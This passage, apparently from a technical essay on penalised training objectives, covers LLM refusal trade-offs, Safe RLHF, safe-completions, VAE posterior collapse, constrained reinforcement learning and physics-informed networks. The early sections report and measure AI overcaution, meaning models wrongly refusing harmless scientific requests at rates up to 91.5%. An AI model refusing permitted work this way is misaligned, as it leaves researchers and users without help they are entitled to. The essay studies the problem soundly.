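Five of these models score zero in the first column, but their wrongful refusal rates range from 3.0% to 91.5%. Kimi K2.6 comes close to the trivial solution of refusing everything. Grok 4.20 refused all the harmful requests and still answered nearly all the harmless ones, so it serves as a reference solution. Wrongful refusal more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, although 4.6 already refused every harmful request in the test.

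The first column rests on only 15 requests, all openly harmful. A simple program counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so an answer it did not count as a refusal may still have been useless to an attacker. Anthropic's refusals of these 15 requests also came from a filter in its service, so the figures describe the whole service, not just the model.

*OPIUM* (2026) tests the effect of pushing a single model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, towards refusal. The researchers added a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to make refusals more likely. Harmful compliance fell from 32.50% to 14.06%, but the share of harmless requests that got a full answer also fell, from 56.29% to 38.36%. When they instead adjusted the vector for both harmlessness and helpfulness, full answers rose to 61.32% and harmful compliance was 27.50%. Both results are better than the original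 model's, but most of the reduction in harmful compliance is lost.

The trade-off doesn't always appear when researchers compare many models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless commands for a robot that looks after patients. The models refused an average of 11.9% of the harmless commands, and this rate had no significant correlation with how often they carried out harmful ones. But among the seven Claude models, those that carried out fewer harmful commands tended to refuse more harmless ones (a correlation of −0.893), and seven Gemini models showed the same pattern (−0.821). One plausible explanation is that some developers' models are better at telling the two kinds of command apart, which hides the trade-off when all the models are pooled.

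### A limit on harm: Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harmlessness as a requirement with a stated limit. Crowdworkers marked each answer safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Asking separate questions made the workers agree with one another more often, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

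These judgements trained two networks, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. A model trained only on rankings can't support a limit, because adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels as well, so that unsafe answers get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The training problem is then to

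maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the designer chooses. They used the Lagrangian method described earlier to adjust the weight on cost, so a model that is within the limit has less to gain from further refusals.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that often gave harmful answers. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for requests that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. The share of harmful answers on the test requests fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges' preferences put the final model 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, so by the usual Elo formula it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons. A model that had only learned to refuse would be unlikely to gain so much in helpfulness, though Elo scores don't measure how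 often the model wrongly refuses.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and 0.5 or less improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. A weight between those they tried might have come closer.

The limit applies to the average cost across answers. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the tenth answer is badly harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but they switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

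*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which would address the example of the one bad answer. That paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes.

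### Holding each reward where it is still useful

Any limit on a reward or cost model is only as good as the model's predictions. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that a rising reward goes with better answers only up to a certain value. They call this value the "proxy point" and try to hold each reward there.

They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a real person's reply. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety stood in for human judgement. The procedure had three steps:

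1. Train the model on each reward alone and record the evaluation score along the way. In both cases the score rose and then fell.
2. Use these records to estimate the evaluation score for every combination of the two rewards, and find the best combination. It differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards were correlated.
3. Train a new model to hold METEOR at 0.23 and intent at 0.48 while changing as little as possible from the original model.

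In the best-performing version, the weight on a reward can become negative, so if intent rises above 0.48, training pushes it back down. A second version set only a minimum for each reward. Its intent score drifted past the target, which may explain why it finished slightly behind. Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights, averaged over five runs. The comparison was reasonably fair, since Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points.

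Moving the targets 10% in either direction made the results worse. With lower targets, the evaluation score improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. Higher targets meant that training optimized both rewards beyond the point where they were useful. A later version searched for the targets during a single run of twice the usual length, which saved most of the preliminary work.

This is narrow evidence for anyone training a chatbot to be harmless, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, neither reward measured harm, and the researchers chose an evaluation score that shows the rise and fall they wanted to study. To apply the method to a harmlessness reward, a developer would have to find the score above which people stop preferring higher-scoring answers, perhaps because those answers have become evasive. Finding that score requires fresh human judgements during training, and Moskovitz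 and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they tried need some access to the true measure of quality.

### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, whose answers can be used for harmless or harmful ends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives.

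Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that whether a model refuses can depend on how a question is worded. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked one question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, then refused a more suspiciously worded question that asked for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a new method called safe completions, withheld the details even when asked the first question. It referred to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

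The new method grades what the model writes. One grader scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale. Helpfulness can be indirect, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. The reward is the product, h · s. These invented scores for a dual-use request show how a product differs from a sum:

| Answer | s | h | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
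| Bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| General overview without dangerous details | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| Full dangerous answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the safety and helpfulness scores, a model that refuses everything still gets a full point for safety on every request. Multiplying the scores instead gives that model nothing, because its helpfulness score is zero. However, a product still lets the model trade some safety for helpfulness, as the fourth row shows. Helpfulness can't make up for a lack of safety only when the safety score is zero.

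Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users. Automatic graders rated the second model safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on harmless and dual-use requests, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale on malicious ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale and a refusal with safety advice gets the second lowest, so much of the gain on malicious requests probably came from better refusals.

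Human reviewers then compared the two models' answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. The automatic graders found a small rise in unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly less serious violations. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

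OpenAI used safe completions in the GPT-5 models it released in 2025, but a later model, GPT-5.5, still refused 57.9% of the harmless protein requests in the table above.

Other researchers have tried to improve the refusals themselves. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a model explain its refusals and suggest alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. Newer models already explain their refusals more often. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 92% of the refusals by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason, while 92% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical one. But a polite explanation is little help to someone whose request was harmless, so wrongful refusals still need to be measured.

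### When refusal is the right answer

Lower helpfulness is sometimes the right result. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. Under their ranking rules, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so a model that learns to refuse becomes less helpful by that measure. As in the railway example, the right comparison is with the best result that still meets the limit. OpenAI's method also keeps some refusals. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it would give someone else.

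It can also be reasonable to refuse some requests that turn out to be harmless. If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, refusing is better in expectation whenever the chance of harm is above one in a thousand. A developer could therefore reasonably accept many wrongful refusals in biology, where a single answer might contribute to a weapon.

This argument works only if the extra refusals prevent harm. Grok 4.20 refused openly harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, but its results don't show how it would handle a harmful request disguised as ordinary research. Claude Opus 4.7's extra refusals might stop such requests, or they might only obstruct scientists. Weidener and colleagues call it an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful harm or mainly get in the way of research.

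For other requests, people disagree about whether the model should refuse. *Blind Refusal* looks at requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. These requests involve breaking a rule, so they aren't harmless in XSTest's sense, but a model that refuses them all treats every rule as equally worth obeying. A test rewards this behaviour if it labels the requests harmful and penalises it if it labels them harmless.

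### How the choice of test requests decides the verdict

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on requests from ten public collections. Two of the collections of harmless requests gave very different results. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject. On the harmful collections they refused between 59.7% and 98.4%. A developer who tested these models only on XSTest would conclude that wrongful refusal was nearly solved and miss the serious problem that shows up on FalseReject.

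XSTest may also measure something different from the newer tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared several older tests with its own measure of wrongful refusal. Results on OR-Bench agreed well with that measure, but results on XSTest had a weak negative correlation with it.

Researchers can make a test for overrefusal harder by choosing requests close to the point where models switch from answering to refusing. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) did this and found that average refusal rates rose in every model family tested. LLaMA2 models did fairly well on the original pool of requests but much worse on the selected ones, while DeepSeek-R1 changed less. Such a test helps find weaknesses, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

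A model's average refusal rate also depends on how many requests of each kind the test contains. For harmless proteins, the four Anthropic models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how partial answers are counted. Across all 19 models, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 20.0%, or 38.0% if answers that left out something substantial count as refusals. *OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason.

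Whether a refusal counts as a success or a failure can depend on how the request is labelled. Weidener and colleagues rank models by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless proteins from the refusal rate on dangerous ones, which puts Grok 4.20 first with a difference of 78.7 percentage points. But their requests about dangerous proteins describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Refusing this request improves a model's score, even though a scientist working on an antidote would consider the refusal a failure.

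A designer should therefore choose the test requests before training and write down how the model ought to treat each one. The harmless requests should cover the subjects users will ask about, including some that sound dangerous. The earlier check for trivial solutions also applies to the test. If an assistant that refuses everything, or one that answers everything, would score well overall, the test needs different requests or different scoring.

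## Reporting every term instead of the total

Like a harmlessness score on its own, a total can hide a failure at the main task. A clear example is the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and generate new data. Its two loss terms have the same units and, in the standard version, the same weight.

### Two models with the same total

A variational autoencoder for images has two networks. The encoder turns each image into a code, a short list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the code. For each position in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from the bell curve with that mean and spread.

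Training minimises

total = distortion + rate

Distortion is the reconstruction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. Suppose a black-and-white image has 784 pixels and the decoder gives the right value of each pixel a probability of 90%. The distortion is then −784 · ln(0.9), or about 83 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

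Rate is the penalty term. It measures how far the encoder's choices for an image are from a default, usually a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 at every position. For one position it equals

½ · (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This is zero only when μ is 0 and σ is 1. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is 2.3 nats. The penalty is needed because a user generates a new image by drawing a random code from the default bell curves and decoding it, which works only if the codes of real images look roughly like random ones. But at a rate of zero, the encoder draws every image's code from the same default bell curves, so the code contains no information about the image. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

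Suppose one model has a rate of 0 and a distortion of 80, and another has a rate of 20 and a distortion of 60. Both totals are 80, so the total doesn't show that the first model doesn't use its code.

A decoder can predict an image well without a code if it draws the image one pixel at a time and predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. During training it is given the true earlier pixels, which are often enough to predict the next. Such a model may generate good new images, so ignoring the code is a failure only for someone who wanted to use the code, perhaps to group similar images or to control what the decoder draws.

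### Rate and distortion on separate axes

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) explains why such models can have the same total. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the total with its sign reversed.) The paper shows that distortion plus rate can never be lower than H, the entropy of the data, which is fixed. At best, each extra nat of rate therefore lowers distortion by one nat. If the networks are flexible enough, models can reach this minimum total with any split of H between the two terms.

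They plotted each trained model as a point, with rate on the horizontal axis and distortion on the vertical one. Models with equal totals lie on the same diagonal, and a model's position along the diagonal shows how much it uses its code. The plot covered 209 training runs of 12 designs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with different weights β on the rate. These four runs all used the same design:

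| β | Rate | Distortion | Rate + distortion | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input: an 8 came back as a 3 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Right digit and stroke width, other details vary |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | Right digit in the right handwriting |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | Nearly perfect copies |

The totals of the runs at β = 1.10 and β = 1.00 differ by less than 0.4%, but only the run at 1.00 has a useful code. Choosing the model with the best total would not have helped, because the best total in the study, 80.2, came from a model with a rate of zero. A low β doesn't solve everything either, because at β = 0.10 the model copied its inputs almost perfectly but generated very poor new images.

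In a smaller experiment, Alemi and colleagues ruled out stalled optimisation as the explanation. They generated data from a hidden biased coin, which landed on one side 70% of the time, and added noise so that each data point carried 0.5 nats of information about the coin. Ordinary training reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly but ended with a rate of 0.0002. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion + |0.5 − rate|. The rate settled at 0.4999, and the codes formed two clusters, with about 70% and 30% of the probability. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

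Alemi and colleagues could set that target because they had made the data themselves and could calculate the right rate. They think a reasonable guess is usually possible for real data. They urge researchers to report rate and distortion separately.

### Keeping the rate above zero

Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, compared the usual remedies on English sentences from the Penn Treebank, using a decoder that wrote one word at a time.

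The oldest remedy, annealing, gradually raises the weight on the rate from 0 to 1, so that the decoder can learn to use the code before the penalty takes effect. Another replaces the rate in the total with max(r, rate), so that lowering the rate below r nats doesn't reduce the total. Pelsmaeker and Aziz instead proposed requiring the rate to be at least r. They enforce this with the Lagrangian method, which lowers the weight on the rate while the rate is below r. They also tested word dropout, which hides some of the earlier words from the decoder so that it relies more on the code.

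| Training | Distortion | Rate | Total | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 118.4 | 0.0 | 118.4 | 0.0 |
| Word dropout | 117.6 | 0.0 | 117.6 | 0.0 |
| Annealing | 115.3 | 3.3 | 118.6 | 6.0 |
| Free allowance | 113.3 | 5.0 | 118.3 | 5.8 |
| Stated minimum | 113.5 | 5.0 | 118.5 | 6.2 |
| Weight adjusted towards a target rate | 112.0 | 6.4 | 118.4 | 7.0 |

The accuracy gap is how much more accurately the decoder predicts the next word with the sentence's own code than with a random one. The model with standard training and the one in the last row have the same total, although one ignores its code and the other relies on it. The model trained with word dropout has the lowest total in the table, and its rate is zero.

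Annealing worked here, but it is unreliable. On two larger collections, from Yahoo and Yelp, models trained with annealing finished with a rate of 0.0, while those with a stated minimum of 5 finished at 5.0 and fitted the data slightly better than models with standard training. The free allowance is weak in a different way, because its penalty switches on abruptly at r, and with high targets it failed to reach the specified rate. Pelsmaeker and Aziz recommend the stated minimum because the designer has only one number to choose and can try a handful of values.

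A stated minimum on the rate doesn't guarantee a useful code. The rate is only an upper bound on the information the code carries about the data, and it also rises when the codes as a group drift away from the default. The accuracy gap is better evidence because it measures whether the decoder uses the code.

In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) attributes collapse to two processes. As a position's spread σ approaches 1, the benefit to reconstruction can shrink faster than the pull of the penalty, and the added noise obscures what the encoder computed, so losing that position does little harm. Demisse reduces the noise by giving the decoder a number with spread σ^λ instead of σ, where λ is at least 1. The new spread is smaller when σ is below 1 and λ is above 1.

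Demisse tested this on small colour photographs with a decoder that works pixel by pixel. The standard model scored 3.518 bits per colour value and the new one 3.494, where lower is better. The scores were similar, but 378 of the standard model's 512 code positions had collapsed, compared with none in the new model.

Demisse's formula calculates the penalty from σ, not from the smaller spread that the decoder receives. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the actual spread is 0.25, and the formula gives a penalty about 0.6 nats lower per position than the standard one. If the published scores use this formula, they understate the rate, and the two models' totals aren't strictly comparable. A report should therefore define each term exactly, especially when a new method changes how one of them is calculated. The remedy can also make newly generated images worse. On a set of handwritten characters, the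 setting with the best reconstructions scored −2,167 for these images, while a milder setting scored −1,776 (higher is better).

### Is the penalty to blame?

Most of these remedies weaken the penalty in some way. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, argue that the penalty need not be the cause. They studied linear variational autoencoders, whose networks only multiply and add. For these models, one can maximise the probability of the data directly, without a rate term. They prove that adding the rate term creates no new local maxima, which are solutions that no small step can improve. If a linear model can get stuck in a collapsed solution, it could also get stuck there without the penalty.

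In their analysis, collapse depends on v, the variance of the decoder's noise in each pixel. If the data vary by less than v in some direction, the model does better by treating that variation as noise than by encoding it. Suppose the data have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The model encodes only the first direction if v = 2, but both if v = 0.5.

Lucas and colleagues then trained nonlinear models with 200 code positions on the handwritten digits. They counted a position as collapsed if its rate was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. They introduced this definition because researchers had not been measuring collapse consistently. With v fixed at 10, 90% of the positions collapsed, compared with 27% at v = 1 and 3% at v = 0.1.

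This is partly a disagreement about names, because v acts as a coefficient within the primary term. With this kind of decoder, distortion is the squared error divided by 2v, plus a term that depends only on v. Multiplying v by ten cuts the weight on the error to a tenth, which shifts the balance between the terms just as multiplying the weight on the rate by ten would. Lucas and colleagues point out this equivalence themselves. The advantage of adjusting v is that the model can learn it during training, because the extra term stops v from drifting to an extreme.

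Learning v didn't fully solve the problem in the nonlinear models. When v started at 10, 74% of the positions collapsed, compared with 23% to 29% when it started at 0.1 or lower. The explanation also doesn't directly apply to Pelsmaeker and Aziz's models, because a decoder that outputs words has no v. For images, a designer who finds a rate near zero should check v before changing the weight on the rate, since many public programs fix v at 1.

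*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) traces collapse in a linear model to hidden factors that the data don't determine uniquely, which also supports looking beyond the penalty.

Some collapse may be harmless, because a model with more positions than it needs can leave some of them unused. The digit model with the best total had 48% of its positions collapsed. A reader therefore can't tell from the collapse rate alone whether a model has failed, and also needs to know how well the code serves its purpose and what other models have achieved.

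### What to put in the report

A report on any objective with a penalty should give these figures for each run:

1. Every term in its own units, before weighting.
2. Every term after weighting, with its coefficient, and the total.
3. The limit on each penalised quantity.
4. A measure of the true goal, taken on data or in situations that the training didn't use.

A report on a training run should also give the same figures for three references: the trivial solution, a run trained without the penalty, and the best known run that stays within the limit.

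In an example with invented numbers, a warehouse robot receives 100 orders a day. The primary term f is the number of orders it fails to deliver, and the penalty g is the number of times it hits a shelf. The penalty's coefficient is 3, and the limit is five collisions a day. The designer measures the true goal by counting how many of 100 orders arrive undamaged in a warehouse where the robot has never trained. The best known run within the limit comes from a hand-written route planner.

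| Run | Undelivered orders, f (coefficient 1) | Collisions, g (limit 5) | Weighted collisions, 3g | Total | Undamaged deliveries in a new warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New robot | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 66 |
| Parked robot | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Trained without the penalty | 4 | 40 | 120 | 124 | 61 |
| Route planner | 16 | 5 | 15 | 31 | 80 |

The new robot has the lowest total and no collisions, so a report with only this row would look like a success.

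The parked robot also has no collisions, so avoiding them is not an achievement on its own. The new robot delivers 70 orders, so it isn't using the trivial solution of staying parked.

Without the penalty, the robot leaves only 4 orders undelivered, but it breaks the limit and damages many of the goods. Its total is also worse than the parked robot's, so a robot just starting to learn could get stuck like the wolf that learned to crash.

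The route planner delivers 14 more orders than the new robot and still stays within the limit of five collisions. Meeting the limit therefore requires giving up at most 12 orders a day, and the new robot has given up at least 14 more for no good reason. The planner's total is one point lower than the new robot's, so the fault lies in the objective, not the search. Any coefficient below 2.8 would put the planner ahead. Better still, the designer could penalize only collisions beyond the fifth, which would give the planner a total of 30 and the new robot 16.

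The last column confirms that the planner's advantage holds in a new warehouse. It also shows that the robot trained without the penalty does damage that f doesn't measure.

### Return and cost in reinforcement learning

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must earn rewards while keeping some harm within a limit, already report the terms separately. They give the return, the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, and the cost, the sum of its violations.

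Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on a task in which a simulated robot travels to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The limit on the average cost was 25 per episode:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
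| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO is the only algorithm within the limit, and it would rank first in a table of costs alone. But its return is about a ninth of what the best three achieved, so it does very little of the task. This is why Tetteh and Fleming judge safety and return together. Each row averages only three or four training runs.

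The best three algorithms broke the limit, so their results can't show how much return is possible within it. A row for a parked robot would also help, because readers could then compare a return of 2.9 with the return from doing nothing.

CPO looks even worse in the last column, where the cost of its worst episodes is more than five times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on this task. As the pressure on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130, so the agents had stopped doing the task and were still unsafe. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, by contrast, several methods brought the worst episodes within the cost limit and kept a high return.

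*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) combines return and cost without adding them up. An algorithm wins a task if it has the highest return among those whose cost is below the limit. The paper tests eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the settings but won only 2, whereas P3O met it in 71% and won 8. Ranking by safety alone would have placed PPO-Lagrangian above P3O, even though it was usually too cautious to win.

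Their tests include a run without the penalty, using PPO, an algorithm that ignores costs. PPO won 2 of the 24 settings, which means that its cost happened to be below the limit there and the other algorithms gained nothing by trying to reduce theirs. In one episode of a navigation task, PPO reached 33 goals by driving straight through the hazards, while a constrained algorithm avoided most of them and still reached 31.

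For some problems, a conventional solver can supply the best known run within the limit. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine industrial planning tasks, such as deciding which power plants to run, and lists a solver's best solution beside each agent's reward and cost.

Returns and limits differ from task to task, so researchers often rescale them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a common protocol for agents trained on recorded data. It scales each return relative to the lowest and highest returns in the recordings, divides each cost by its limit, and counts an agent as safe if its average rescaled cost is at most 1. In the navigation task above, CPO's cost of 19 would become 0.76. Agents with rescaled costs of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as safe, so a researcher who compares the returns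 of safe agents gives no extra credit for pushing the cost to zero.

### Where separate terms can still mislead

The more columns a report has, the easier it is to find one that favours the new method. If each of ten independent columns has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 40%. The designer can guard against this by writing down the deciding rule before training. *CRAX* uses the best return among runs within the limit, which is a good default.

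The reference runs take time and need as much care as the new one, because a researcher who tunes only the new method can easily make it look better than it is. In *CRAX*, three algorithms earned rewards of 25 to 34 on a block-pushing task. Changing one setting unrelated to safety raised all three to about 81 and put them ahead of an algorithm that had been beating them.

Repeated runs matter too, because an average from only a few runs can be imprecise. Tomilin and colleagues found that the typical margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than twenty because the first three happened to agree. All their experiments took two weeks on one fast chip, and they estimate that an older simulator would have taken nearly a year. A designer who can do only one full training run may have to make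 the comparisons with smaller models.

Averages over tasks can hide losses even when each term is reported separately, as the average over five mathematics tests did in the GDPO study. In *CRAX*, an algorithm that simply subtracts the cost from the reward met the limit in 50% of the settings overall, but the rate was 88% in the easiest settings, 38% in the middle ones and 25% in the hardest. Someone planning to use the algorithm on a hard task needs the 25% figure.

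Models can also differ when all their reported terms are nearly equal. In *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained variational autoencoders with 32 code positions on handwritten characters. One method updated the encoder more often than the decoder. Their own method passed each reconstruction back through the encoder and penalised any difference between the new code and the original.

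| Training method | Distortion | Rate | Estimated information in the code | Active positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra encoder updates | 86.5 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 6 of 32 |
| Penalty on re-encoding | 87.0 | 2.55 | 2.39 | 26 of 32 |

You can't tell from the two terms or the estimate of information that one code uses 6 positions and the other 26. More active positions aren't automatically better, because in the model with 26 they share only about 2.5 nats, or roughly a tenth of a nat each. Tu and colleagues therefore also tested the codes on a task. A program started from an arbitrary code and adjusted its numbers until the decoder reproduced a given picture. This took about 16,200 steps with their method and about 35,900 with extra encoder updates. They trained each model with the same single random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a designer who needs codes for this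 kind of search would learn more from this test than from the rate and distortion.

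## Testing whether a zero penalty means the requirement is met

A report that lists every term separately can still mislead if the designer measured the penalty only at the points training used to lower it. Neural networks that solve physical equations are useful for studying this problem because the exact solution is often known, so researchers can measure how wrong a network with almost no penalty is.

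### How a network solves an equation

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rate at which it changes. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, learns the solution of one such equation. It takes a time or place as input and outputs the quantity there, such as the temperature of a metal bar. Standard software can calculate the derivatives of the network's output, and from these the equation error, which is how far the output is from satisfying the equation at a given point. Training minimises

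total = average squared equation error at the sample points + squared errors in the starting and boundary conditions

The starting conditions fix the state at time zero, and the boundary conditions fix what happens at the edges. The penalty term is the equation error, which should be zero everywhere, but training measures it only at the sample points.

Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, used a weight on a spring as their main example:

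1.5u'' = −1.5u, with u(0) = −2 and u'(0) = 0

Here u is the weight's position and u'' is its acceleration. The weight starts at rest, two units to one side, and its true motion is u = −2 cos(t). The trivial solution u = 0, in which the weight never moves, satisfies the equation everywhere and gets only the starting position wrong, which adds (−2 − 0)² = 4 to the total.

A network can avoid even that penalty by departing from the true curve between two sample points. Suppose time runs from 0 to 10 and there are no sample points between t = 1.57 and t = 2.07. At t = 1.57, the weight passes through zero at a speed of 2. If the network then follows the curve u = 2s(1 − 2s)², where s is the time since t = 1.57, the weight comes to rest at zero by t = 2.07 and can stay there until t = 10.

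| Function | Equation error at the sample points (squared, average) | Starting error (squared) | Total | Equation error at fresh points (squared, average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True motion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero throughout | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| True motion, then zero from t = 2.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 7 |

The true motion and the curve that stops have the same total, but checking the equation at a thousand fresh points spread over the whole range would distinguish them, because the equation error of the curve that stops reaches 24 inside the gap. This check would not rule out the weight that never moves, because its equation error is zero everywhere and only the starting condition excludes it.

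If the gap were half as long, the curve would have to bend more sharply, and the average squared error inside the gap would roughly quadruple. Sharp bends are hard for an ordinary network to learn. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (Morrow, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Placing the sample points closer together therefore makes this false solution harder to reach.

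With 68 random sample points, Leiteritz and Pflüger's network reproduced the true motion accurately. With 32, its prediction usually dropped to zero partway through, at an unusually large gap between points, where the equation error spiked. They added a penalty on the steepest slope of the equation error at any sample point, so an error that is small at a point but climbs steeply beside it still adds to the total. With this gradient penalty, 32 points were enough. When they also placed the points on a regular grid, 12 were enough, and no other combination they tried worked with so few.

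Random points leave some large gaps by chance, whereas the gaps in a regular grid are all equal. Leiteritz and Pflüger compared the two layouts by training 30 networks for each number of points from 10 to 50 and checking each network against the true motion at 1,000 evenly spaced times. With about 20 points, nearly all runs on a regular grid succeeded and most runs on random points failed. Leiteritz and Pflüger suspected that regular grids would do poorly in higher dimensions. A grid with 12 points per side needs 144 points in two dimensions and 20,736 in four.

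*Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) reports a trivial solution to a problem that the researchers split into two regions. When the dividing line was horizontal, the solution in one region was zero everywhere, which still minimised all the losses. A conventional solver gave the same non-zero solution wherever they drew the line.

### Four explanations for the failures

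Researchers disagree about why PINNs fail. Much of the argument concerns the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at a constant speed β. If the pattern starts as sin(x), the exact solution is sin(x − βt). At high speeds, a PINN often outputs values near zero over most of the domain.

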